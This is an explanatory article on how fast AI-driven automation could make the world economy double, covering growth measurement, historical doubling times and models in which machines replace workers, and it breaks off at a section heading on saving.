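# How fast AI could make the economy double, and why monthly doubling is considered implausible

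## Growth rates, doubling times and what they measure

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 20 to 25 years. Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cut the doubling time to one year by around 2040, and a few have spoken of months or weeks. People who disagree about such forecasts are often answering different questions: what physics and engineering allow, what would follow if machines could do all the work people now do for pay, or what will probably happen by a given date. In each case, a doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity doubles.

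### Output and productivity

The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDPs. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians include the value of a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it.

GDP in current dollars rises when prices rise, even if nobody produces anything more. Claims about growth therefore nearly always concern real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Real output rose by about 1.1 percent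 from the second quarter to the third.

Output per person is real GDP divided by population. It reflects how rich people are better than total GDP does, since a country can double its GDP just by doubling its population. The details of the definition can decide an argument about growth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others bet on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Their terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), specify the official data series and its price index, and count only human beings in the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet.

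Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which the OECD (2021) prefers to output per worker. In US nonfarm business it rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, so labour productivity rises whenever firms install more machines, even if nobody has learned to use them better. For that reason, the OECD explains, economists often prefer total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital (machines, buildings, software and the like).

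Growth accounting puts these pieces together. In the version that Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, sets out, the equation is

growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

In practice, the weight α is capital's share of total costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7 percent, and labour input, which combines hours with the skills and experience of the workforce, grew by 1.1 percent. The bureau puts the growth of the two inputs combined at 1.7 percent, which implies an α of a little under 0.4. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of the growth in output, labour about 0.7 and total factor productivity 0.8. These contributions add up to 2.5 rather than 2.6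 because of rounding.

Economists calculate total factor productivity growth indirectly, as the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists new technology among its causes, along with efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of what yearly doubling would require. Suppose the capital stock doubles every year along with output, while labour keeps growing at its 2025 pace and α stays constant. Total factor productivity would then have to rise by about 53 percent a year. In the bureau's data, it rose by an average of 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025. The main weakness of this calculation is that it holds α fixed. If machines took over most of what workers do, α, the weight on capital, would rise towards one, and adding machines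 could account for much more of the growth.

### From growth rate to doubling time

Let output grow at a constant continuous rate g, so that growth compounds at every instant. After t years, output is e^(gt) times what it was at the start. Setting e^(gT) equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

A continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year doubles output every year. Newspapers and statistical offices usually quote annual growth instead, which is the percentage by which output exceeds its level a year earlier. By that measure, the same growth is 100 percent a year. An annual rate r, written as a fraction, corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r), so the doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

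Most people estimate doubling time in years with the rule of 70, which divides 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. At 5 percent, the answer is 14 years. McGraw Hill's *Rule of 70*, a textbook supplement, derives the rule by replacing ln(1 + r) with r, which is nearly right when r is small. Rosenfeld notes in *A quick note on doubling time* that the logarithm is an infinite sum, r − r²/2 + r³/3 and so on, and that the rule keeps only the first term. At 2 percent the second term is 0.0002, small enough to ignore, but at high rates the omitted terms matter a great deal. The website Resilience uses the example of 70 percent growth, for which the rule gives a doubling time of one year, although output after a year is only 1.7 times its starting level. Applied to the annual growth rate of an economy that doubles every month, the rule gives a doubling time of about an hour and a half.

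The table uses the exact formula. The last three columns show output as a multiple of today's, assuming the growth rate never changes.

| Annual growth | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| 4.7% | 0.046 | 15 years | 1.05 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
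| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 1.10 | 1.61 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 0.154 | 4.5 years | 1.17 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 1.30 | 3.7 | 51 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 2 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 300% | 1.386 | 6 months | 4 | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| 409,500% | 8.318 | 1 month | 4,096 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^54 |

An economy that doubles every month doubles twelve times in a year, so it ends the year producing 4,096 (2¹²) times as fast as it began. Its total output over that year would be about 490 times a year's output at the old pace, with half of it produced in the final month. The last figure in the table is roughly ten thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth, so monthly doubling could only last a short time.

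Economists who study AI often use "explosive growth" to mean growth much slower than yearly or monthly doubling. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and later Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set the threshold at 30 percent a year for the world economy, about ten times the usual rate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the same threshold. In continuously compounded terms, yearly doubling is more than two and a half times as fast as that, and monthly doubling is about 32 times as fast. Evidence for explosive growth is therefore not by itself evidence for an economy that doubles every year.

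### Levels before rates

Few people have a feel for how 15 percent growth would differ from 5 percent. They are better at judging levels. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes only about 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today.

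The required growth rates are higher if the acceleration starts later. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five of those 15 years, it would have to average about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten for people to end up twice as rich, and almost 25 percent for them to end up ten times as rich.

Many forecasts of fast doubling leave out how long the pace lasts, which determines how large the economy becomes. Three yearly doublings make an economy eight times as large, while fifteen make it more than 32,000 times as large. A forecaster can expect three yearly doublings and still think fifteen absurd.

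### Other things that double

A doubling of the growth rate is easy to confuse with a doubling of output. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, so the growth rate nearly doubled, but output rose only about 1 percent that quarter. If the faster pace held, the doubling time would fall from 32 years to between 16 and 17. One quarter is weak evidence that the pace will last, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent and later raised that to 4.3 percent.

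AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but it is a poor guide to what they add to GDP. Some of it goes to suppliers, such as chip makers and data centres, and some is money that customers used to spend elsewhere. Growth from a small base also adds little to output. If a company's sales equal a thousandth of the economy, doubling them adds at most 0.1% to output. Ten such doublings would make its sales about as large as today's whole economy, so either the doublings stop or the economy starts to grow along with the company.

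The distinction between shares and totals also matters for computing power. The research group Epoch AI finds that the amount of new AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their own computing faster than the world total by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the total grows.

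Even the total is only loosely connected to GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth of each kind of good, weighted by what people spend on it, so a product that takes up 1 percent of spending can double and barely move the average. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* observes that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, amounts to growth of about 40 percent a year. Over the same long period, US GDP kept growing at 2 or 3 percent a year.

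The doubling time cited most often in discussions of AI progress is for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of mostly software tasks. It then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period, and about 131 days for models since 2023.

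These doublings are unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

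METR staff reported in November 2026 that AI progress remains rapid and is getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But doubling the length of task a model can handle does not necessarily double the model's output, much less the economy's.

### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

Every row of the table describes steady exponential growth, with a constant growth rate and doubling time, which appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. If the world economy went from doubling every 23 years to doubling every year, the line would bend upwards, and the current growth rate would be a bad guide to how long the next doubling would take. For example, an economy that grows by a steady 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years, but one that grows by 3 percent this year, 4 percent next year,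 5 percent the year after, and so on, doubles in just under ten.

Growth can accelerate much faster than that. Suppose the first doubling takes 24 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The next four take 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and 18 months. After 46.5 years the economy is 32 times its original size, and the next doubling takes only nine months. If this pattern continued forever, the doubling times would add up to 48 years, at which point output would be infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real economy can reach infinite output, so growth would have to slow before then.

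A new technology can also raise output once and then stop adding to growth. If it makes the economy 50% larger over ten years, it adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. For the first few years, the GDP figures would look much like those at the start of a lasting acceleration.

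## What the historical record shows and how far it can be extrapolated

Growth in world output has accelerated enormously over the past two thousand years, though not since about 1980. The table below dates each doubling since the year 1, using estimates of gross world product compiled by Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The estimates are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. Doublings that fall between two of Roodman's dates are dated by assuming steady growth between them.

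| World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Reached in about | Time since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1 | |
| 157 | 1085 | 1,085 years |
| 314 | 1555 | 470 years |
| 627 | 1788 | 233 years |
| 1,254 | 1875 | 87 years |
| 2,509 | 1908 | 33 years |
| 5,018 | 1940 | 32 years |
| 10,035 | 1964 | 24 years |
| 20,070 | 1980 | 16 years |
| 40,141 | 2002 | 22 years |

In 2019, the last year in the series, output was about 8 percent short of double its 2002 level. It had doubled since 2000, so the latest doubling took 19 years. That is slightly faster than the usual estimate of 20 to 25 years, partly because price-adjusted figures give more weight to China and other poorer countries that have grown quickly.

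The acceleration is much less regular before the year 1. In Roodman's series, output nearly doubled in each of the two millennia after 3000 BCE, then doubled between 1000 and 500 BCE. The next doubling took almost 1,100 years.

All the early figures are very uncertain. The population estimates come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the incomes per person from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose earliest estimates are for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman assumes that income per person in 10,000 BCE was $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, the series shows income per person falling in the century of the Black Death, when incomes in Europe probably rose.

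Other sources are little help as a check because they share the same origins. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for every date before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The economist Brad De Long produced the other long series by inferring incomes from population growth. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 under De Long's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates.

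A population database that Roodman uses gives its possible error as 25 percent either way for 1700 and 75 percent for the year 1. With an error of up to 75 percent in the figure for the year 1, the average doubling time from then to 1500 could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,500 years.

### The fastest growth in single countries

Much better data exist for the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of its history. According to Roodman, its output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, a rate that doubles it every 41 years. Over the past 150 years the rate was a little higher, and economists usually round it to 2 percent, a doubling time of 35 years. Railways, electricity and computers did not change the average growth rate for long. Total output grew faster than output per person because the population was also growing, by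 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s but only 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

Countries that start far behind the technological frontier can grow several times as fast as countries at the frontier. Japan's real GDP grew by a little over 9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, doubling every eight years or slightly less. China's official figures show growth of about 9.5 percent a year over the four decades after 1978, doubling every seven to eight years, though some economists think these figures are too high. No large economy has sustained growth much faster than this, and doubling every year would be nearly eight times as fast.

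Both countries were catching up. They could adopt technology already developed elsewhere, move workers from farms to factories and invest a large share of their output. Japan's growth fell once it had closed most of the gap. Their experience shows that building factories, cities and skills takes years even when the inventions already exist. But neither country could manufacture workers, so we cannot determine from their growth how fast an economy would grow if machines did the work.

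### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered what is still the best-known explanation for the long acceleration. It starts from an economy with a fixed amount of land. Output Y depends on technology A and population P:

Y = A × P^α, with α below one

Because α is below one, adding people without improving technology lowers output per person. Kremer combined this with two assumptions. One comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income is back where it was. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer people, and population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. The other assumption is that each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone else can then copy. Twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, so technology's growth rate is proportional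 to population. Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = k × P

where k is a constant. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is the hyperbolic growth described in the previous section, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more general version makes the growth rate proportional to size raised to a power B. When B is zero, growth is exponential. When B is one, the growth rate doubles each time size doubles, as in Kremer's theory. With any B above zero, size reaches infinity in a finite time. Kremer estimated B for world population at 1.03 and 1.22, using data going back a million years.

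In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

The forecast failed because birth rates fell. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. The economist Oded Galor attributes it to new technology, which made education more valuable and so led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each.

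In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The demographic transition broke the last link. Countries now use extra output mainly to raise living standards, and the richest often have the lowest birth rates. Growth in output has slowed less than growth in population, since incomes have kept rising, but a larger economy no longer automatically produces proportionately more inventors. Machines that could do research might restore the link, which is one reason Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, considered explosive growth from advanced AI plausible.

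### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the same history into a few "growth modes", long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Most fast-growing activities slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very occasionally, one transforms the economy instead, and total output starts to grow at that activity's pace.

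The May 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gives the fullest account of Hanson's method. The data are 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly De Long's, with newer population figures for the period before farming. Hanson gives each growth mode an exponential curve and chooses the curves' starting levels and growth rates to minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10 percent error counts equally whether the economy is small or large.

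One version of the model adds up four exponential curves. Another combines three, using the formula

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x and y are the output of the old and new modes. With a equal to one, this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more sudden, and a smaller one makes it more gradual. The estimate of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and only 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson's interpretation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

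The table gives the doubling times in both versions. "Speed-up" is the previous mode's doubling time divided by the new one's. Hunting is compared with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time, three modes | Speed-up | Doubling time, four modes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 | 230,000 years | 150 |
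| Farming | 909 years | 250 | 860 years | 270 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | | | 58 years | 15 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 145 | 15 years | 4 |

Hanson assumes that the speed-up to the next growth mode will resemble an earlier one, and estimates the new doubling time by dividing the industrial doubling time by each earlier speed-up. The three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

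Hanson's forecast of the economy's future doubling time became shorter as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years and said the change might come within about 50 years. By March 2000, the abstract of *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) gave "weeks, not years", with the transition due within a century. The abstract of what appears to be the final version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives "days, not years", but says that the evidence suggests this only weakly.

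The two versions of the model fit history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, yet their forecasts range from 1.3 weeks to four years, a factor of about 160. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether the industrial revolution is modeled as one big jump, which implies that the next should also be big, or as two smaller steps, which implies that the next could be small.

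Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold.

The years since 2000 provide another test. In the three-mode version, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020, so growth should still have been rising towards the 6.3-year doubling time. The formula predicts that output would double in about 13 years after 2000, but in Roodman's data it took 19 years. De Long's series adds growth to account for new and better products, but even with the same adjustment to Roodman's data, the doubling took about 16 years. So far, the version that forecasts doubling in weeks has done worse than the one that allows a year or more.

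Hanson's dates for the start of the next growth mode are even vaguer, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the version and the assumptions. A commenter on *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is a weak prediction because most people who hear it will die before anyone can check it.

Hanson mentions two things that might cause the jump: nanotechnology, and computers that replace most human labour, which Hanson has also modelled as an economy of emulated human minds. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double, so the pace of a new growth mode may be visible long before it dominates the economy. By 2000, computer hardware had been improving for decades with a doubling time of one to two years. But the same reasoning applies to any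 fast-growing industry, and in Hanson's own account nearly all of them slow down before they change the economy's overall growth rate.

### Roodman's explosion

Roodman, who did this work at Open Philanthropy, kept Kremer's idea of growth that rises with size but applied it to output and added chance. In Roodman's model the growth rate at each moment is

s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is world output, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, and δ allows for decay. Shocks such as plagues and wars change the size of the economy and therefore all later growth. Each run of the model gives a different history, and in some runs the economy takes off thousands of years early.

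Roodman fitted the model to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. In the model, starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. With other choices of data, the median year is 2041, 2060 or 2073.

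With these estimates and no shocks, the time left before projected output becomes infinite is always about 2.6 times the current doubling time. The doubling time is a year when about two and a half years are left, and a month when about eleven weeks are left. It keeps shrinking toward zero, and there is no reason on this path to expect it to settle at any value along the way.

The model fits recent growth badly. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, the preferred estimates imply growth of about 7 percent a year, but actual growth averaged about 3.6 percent from 2010 to 2019. When Roodman fitted the model to successively longer stretches of history and checked its forecast of the next observation, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecast, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. A model with the right structure would not miss in the same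 direction so many times in a row. Adding recent data also makes the predicted explosion later. Its median year was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters at very high growth rates. For instance, new technology takes time to spread, and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy from the Sun. In a related simulation, Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up, and the explosive growth turned into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and could speed up sharply or shrink.

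### Weak data and a one-off revolution

The most thorough criticism of this kind of extrapolation is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the 20th century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Several archaeological datasets, some of which estimate population from radiocarbon dates, did not clearly show the pattern, and the most reliable data were slightly at odds with it.

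Garfinkel also questions Kremer's mechanism. If one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data, the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth, and the theory probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does. If there was only a single transition, there is no particular historical reason to expect another acceleration.

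This is a serious problem for charts like the one in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's figures to show growth rising roughly in line with the size of the economy. De Long worked out early incomes from population growth, so part of the pattern comes from the method. The problem affects Roodman's result less. Raising or lowering every observation in line with its estimated error moved the median explosion date only to 2043 or 2050. But that check shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it would not detect independent errors that happened to look like a trend. Garfinkel is also mainly disputing the claim that growth rises in strict proportion to size (a B of one), whereas Roodman estimates a B of 0.55, which is still enough for an explosion.

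In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up. Christiano argued that without them, the choice between continuous acceleration and three separate exponentials depends more on which theory is more plausible to begin with. Continuous acceleration with random shocks has fewer adjustable parameters. It also fits better after 1500, where the data are best and the doubling time falls over several centuries instead of all at once. Christiano counted the slow growth of recent decades as evidence against continuous acceleration.

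The point about simplicity counts somewhat against Hanson's model but less against Garfinkel's alternative. A single transition that took three or four centuries to spread around the world would also make the doubling time fall gradually after 1500. Such a transition is hard to distinguish from the last stretch of a much longer acceleration using only data from the transition period.

In another reply, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky grants Garfinkel's reading of the data but disputes what follows from it. He points out that a history of separate phases still contains sudden accelerations, so another could follow. He concedes that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker without a long accelerating trend behind it. That seems right, because past accelerations alone don't provide even the rough date and rate that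 a trend would.

Growth since the industrial revolution may have been slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If so, its growth rate falls as its level rises, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The paper covers productivity, not total output, in economies where people did the research. Still, its data are far better than Roodman's, and extrapolating from them points to slowing growth instead of acceleration.

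### Extrapolating from two or three transitions

Hanson's forecast relies on only three past speed-ups, or four in the other version. One of these compares the growth of human societies with that of animal brains. If each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the chance that the next one falls between the smallest and largest of three past speed-ups is only one half. Even if every number in the three-mode version were exact, the next doubling time would be as likely to fall outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it. If only the transitions to farming and industry count, the chance falls to one third.

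The assumption is hard to test. Hanson also supposed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and that pattern has already failed in the preferred version. World output doubled between seven and nine times in each of the hunting and farming modes. By 2000 it had already doubled more than nine times in the industrial mode, so the two dates this method produced for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, had passed before Hanson published them.

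Growth has been steady for 150 years, but the two earlier transitions show that a long steady period can end in a large change. Someone in 1600 could have pointed to a much longer record of slow growth and wrongly concluded that growth could not change much. Two transitions cannot show how likely another one is, however. That would require comparing a set of economies that had reached today's size to see whether they sped up again, and there is only one world economy.

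The historical record also doesn't show how large a jump to expect, even if another is coming. The doubling time fell by a factor of nearly 70 between the doubling that ended in about 1085 and the one that ended in 1980. The same fall from 20 years would bring it to between three and four months, but the original fall took nine centuries. The doubling time fell most steeply when it went from 233 years to 33 over two doublings, and the next doubling took 32 years. A fall of that size today would cut the doubling time from 20 years to just under three, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

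## Growth models in which machines replace workers

No economy in the historical record could manufacture its own workers, so economists who want to know how fast one would grow have to use models. Most of these extend a model that Robert Solow published in 1956, in which output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here α is the weight on capital from growth accounting, often put at about a third. Each year people save a share s of output and spend it on new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out. Dividing both amounts by the capital stock gives

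growth rate of capital = s / v − δ

where v is the capital-output ratio, the value of machines, buildings and infrastructure divided by yearly output. An economy with $300 billion of capital that produces $100 billion a year has a ratio of 3 years.

### More machines than workers can use

If α is one third, doubling the capital stock while the workforce and technology stay the same raises output by only 26 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world. The laptops make people more productive at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use another one.

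Because output rises more slowly than capital, the ratio of capital to output, v, goes up as capital accumulates, and growth slows. For example, an economy might start with v at 3 years, lose 5 percent of its capital to wear each year and save 20 percent of its output. If nothing else changes, capital stops growing once v reaches 4 years, because all the saving then goes to replacing worn-out capital. Output has risen by only 15 percent by then. Even if people saved everything they produced, growth would stop when output was about 2.6 times its starting level.

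In this model, lasting growth has to come from more workers or better technology. Saving more raises a country's growth rate only temporarily.

### Machines that do the work

Davidson then imagines Google announcing robots that can do anything a human worker can do, at lower cost. People can now use output to build more labour as well as more equipment. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, because the machines include the workers. The capital-output ratio no longer rises as capital accumulates, so the whole economy can keep growing at the rate

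g = s / v − δ

Full automation lets capital drive growth indefinitely, but the pace still depends on how much people save and how much the machines cost. With a capital-output ratio of 3 years, 5 percent depreciation and 20 percent saving, the economy grows 1.7 percent a year, slower than the world economy grows now. If people saved everything, they would have nothing to consume and could not survive, but growth would reach its maximum for that ratio. The continuous growth rate would be about 28 percent, and output would double in just under two and a half years.

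The table gives doubling times for other combinations, still with 5 percent depreciation.

| Capital-output ratio | Saving 20% | Saving 40% | Saving 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 42 years | 8.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 4.6 years | 2.0 years | 9 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 years | 11 months | 4 months |

Longer-lasting machines would speed up growth only slightly. If all output were saved and the capital-output ratio were 3 years, ending depreciation would shorten the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.1. Saving cannot exceed 100 percent of output, so much faster growth requires a lower capital-output ratio. Even with all output saved, the ratio would have to be about 16 months for the economy to double in a year, and about six weeks for it to double in a month.

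The ratio of capital to output would fall if machines became cheaper or if firms used them for more of the day. A factory that runs around the clock instead of 40 hours a week can make about four times as much with the same building. But the machines that replace workers are also capital, so buying them would push the ratio up.

Davidson's report applies the robot scenario to a range of published growth models, mostly keeping their assumptions about saving and technology. With plausible numbers, many of them give growth above 30 percent a year, including some in which technology improves at a fixed pace. Davidson puts the chance that such robots would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three, and the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent.

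Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, put many of these models into a common framework. They find that capital can drive growth by itself, even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers, once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. Trammell and Korinek note that today the elasticity is at most about one.

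In other models, machines can build more machines but cannot replace people in making what consumers buy. In one version, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is a third and the machines double every year, consumption doubles only every three years.

### What an artificial worker costs

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) try to estimate what the machines would cost. Their simplest model assumes that AI systems can do all human work, that technology and hardware prices stay constant, and that people save a constant share of output. People divide these savings between AI workers and other capital in the proportions that maximize growth.

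For the price of an AI worker, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices they use, enough computing power to match it costs about $15,000. With 2019 figures for US output, capital and employment, their growth rate before depreciation is approximately

g = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

where c is the cost of one AI worker in dollars. At $15,000 and 20 percent saving, growth is about 30 percent a year. That implies a capital-output ratio of only eight months, compared with three and a half years in the 2019 data. If people saved 46 percent, output would double every year. If AI workers and equipment wore out at 30 percent a year, the necessary saving would rise to 66 percent.

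The costs are very uncertain. If the estimate of the brain's computing power were ten times as high, growth at a 20 percent saving rate would fall to about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out robot bodies, but note that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent before depreciation. Many would not, because a lot of work happens on computers. The price of computing has also been halving about every two and a half years.

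A bigger problem is how the ratio falls to eight months. In 2019 each American worker had almost $390,000 of capital. In the fastest-growing version of the model, each AI worker has about $6,400. Sixty times as many workers therefore share the same equipment and produce about eighteen times as much with it. That is a lot to expect of factories, power stations and roads, even if many of them now sit idle at night.

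This happens because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at one. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite estimates for the United States of between 0.45 and 0.87. If the elasticity is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the capital-output ratio is about 1.8 years. Growth with 20 percent saving is then 11 percent instead of 30, and the economy cannot double in a year even if people save everything. Making AI workers free would lower the ratio only to about one year. They would still need equipment, and its cost would limit growth unless technology improved.

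The same formula gives very fast growth if computing gets much cheaper. After ten more years of falling prices, an AI worker would cost less than $1,000, and output would double about every four months with a saving rate of only 20 percent. But each worker would have about $400 of equipment. Nobody has seen an economy with anything like so little equipment per worker, so it would be a mistake to treat the four-month doubling time as a forecast.

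Erdil and Besiroglu also find that delays between saving and new productive capacity make only a minor difference. By their equations, an average delay of one year reduces growth from 30 percent to 24 percent, and a delay of three years to 19 percent. Delays matter more when growth is faster. A one-year delay would turn yearly doubling into doubling every 18 months, and monthly doubling into doubling every three and a half months.

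Erdil and Besiroglu also consider regulation, scarce resources and other obstacles, and judge that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

### How much people would save

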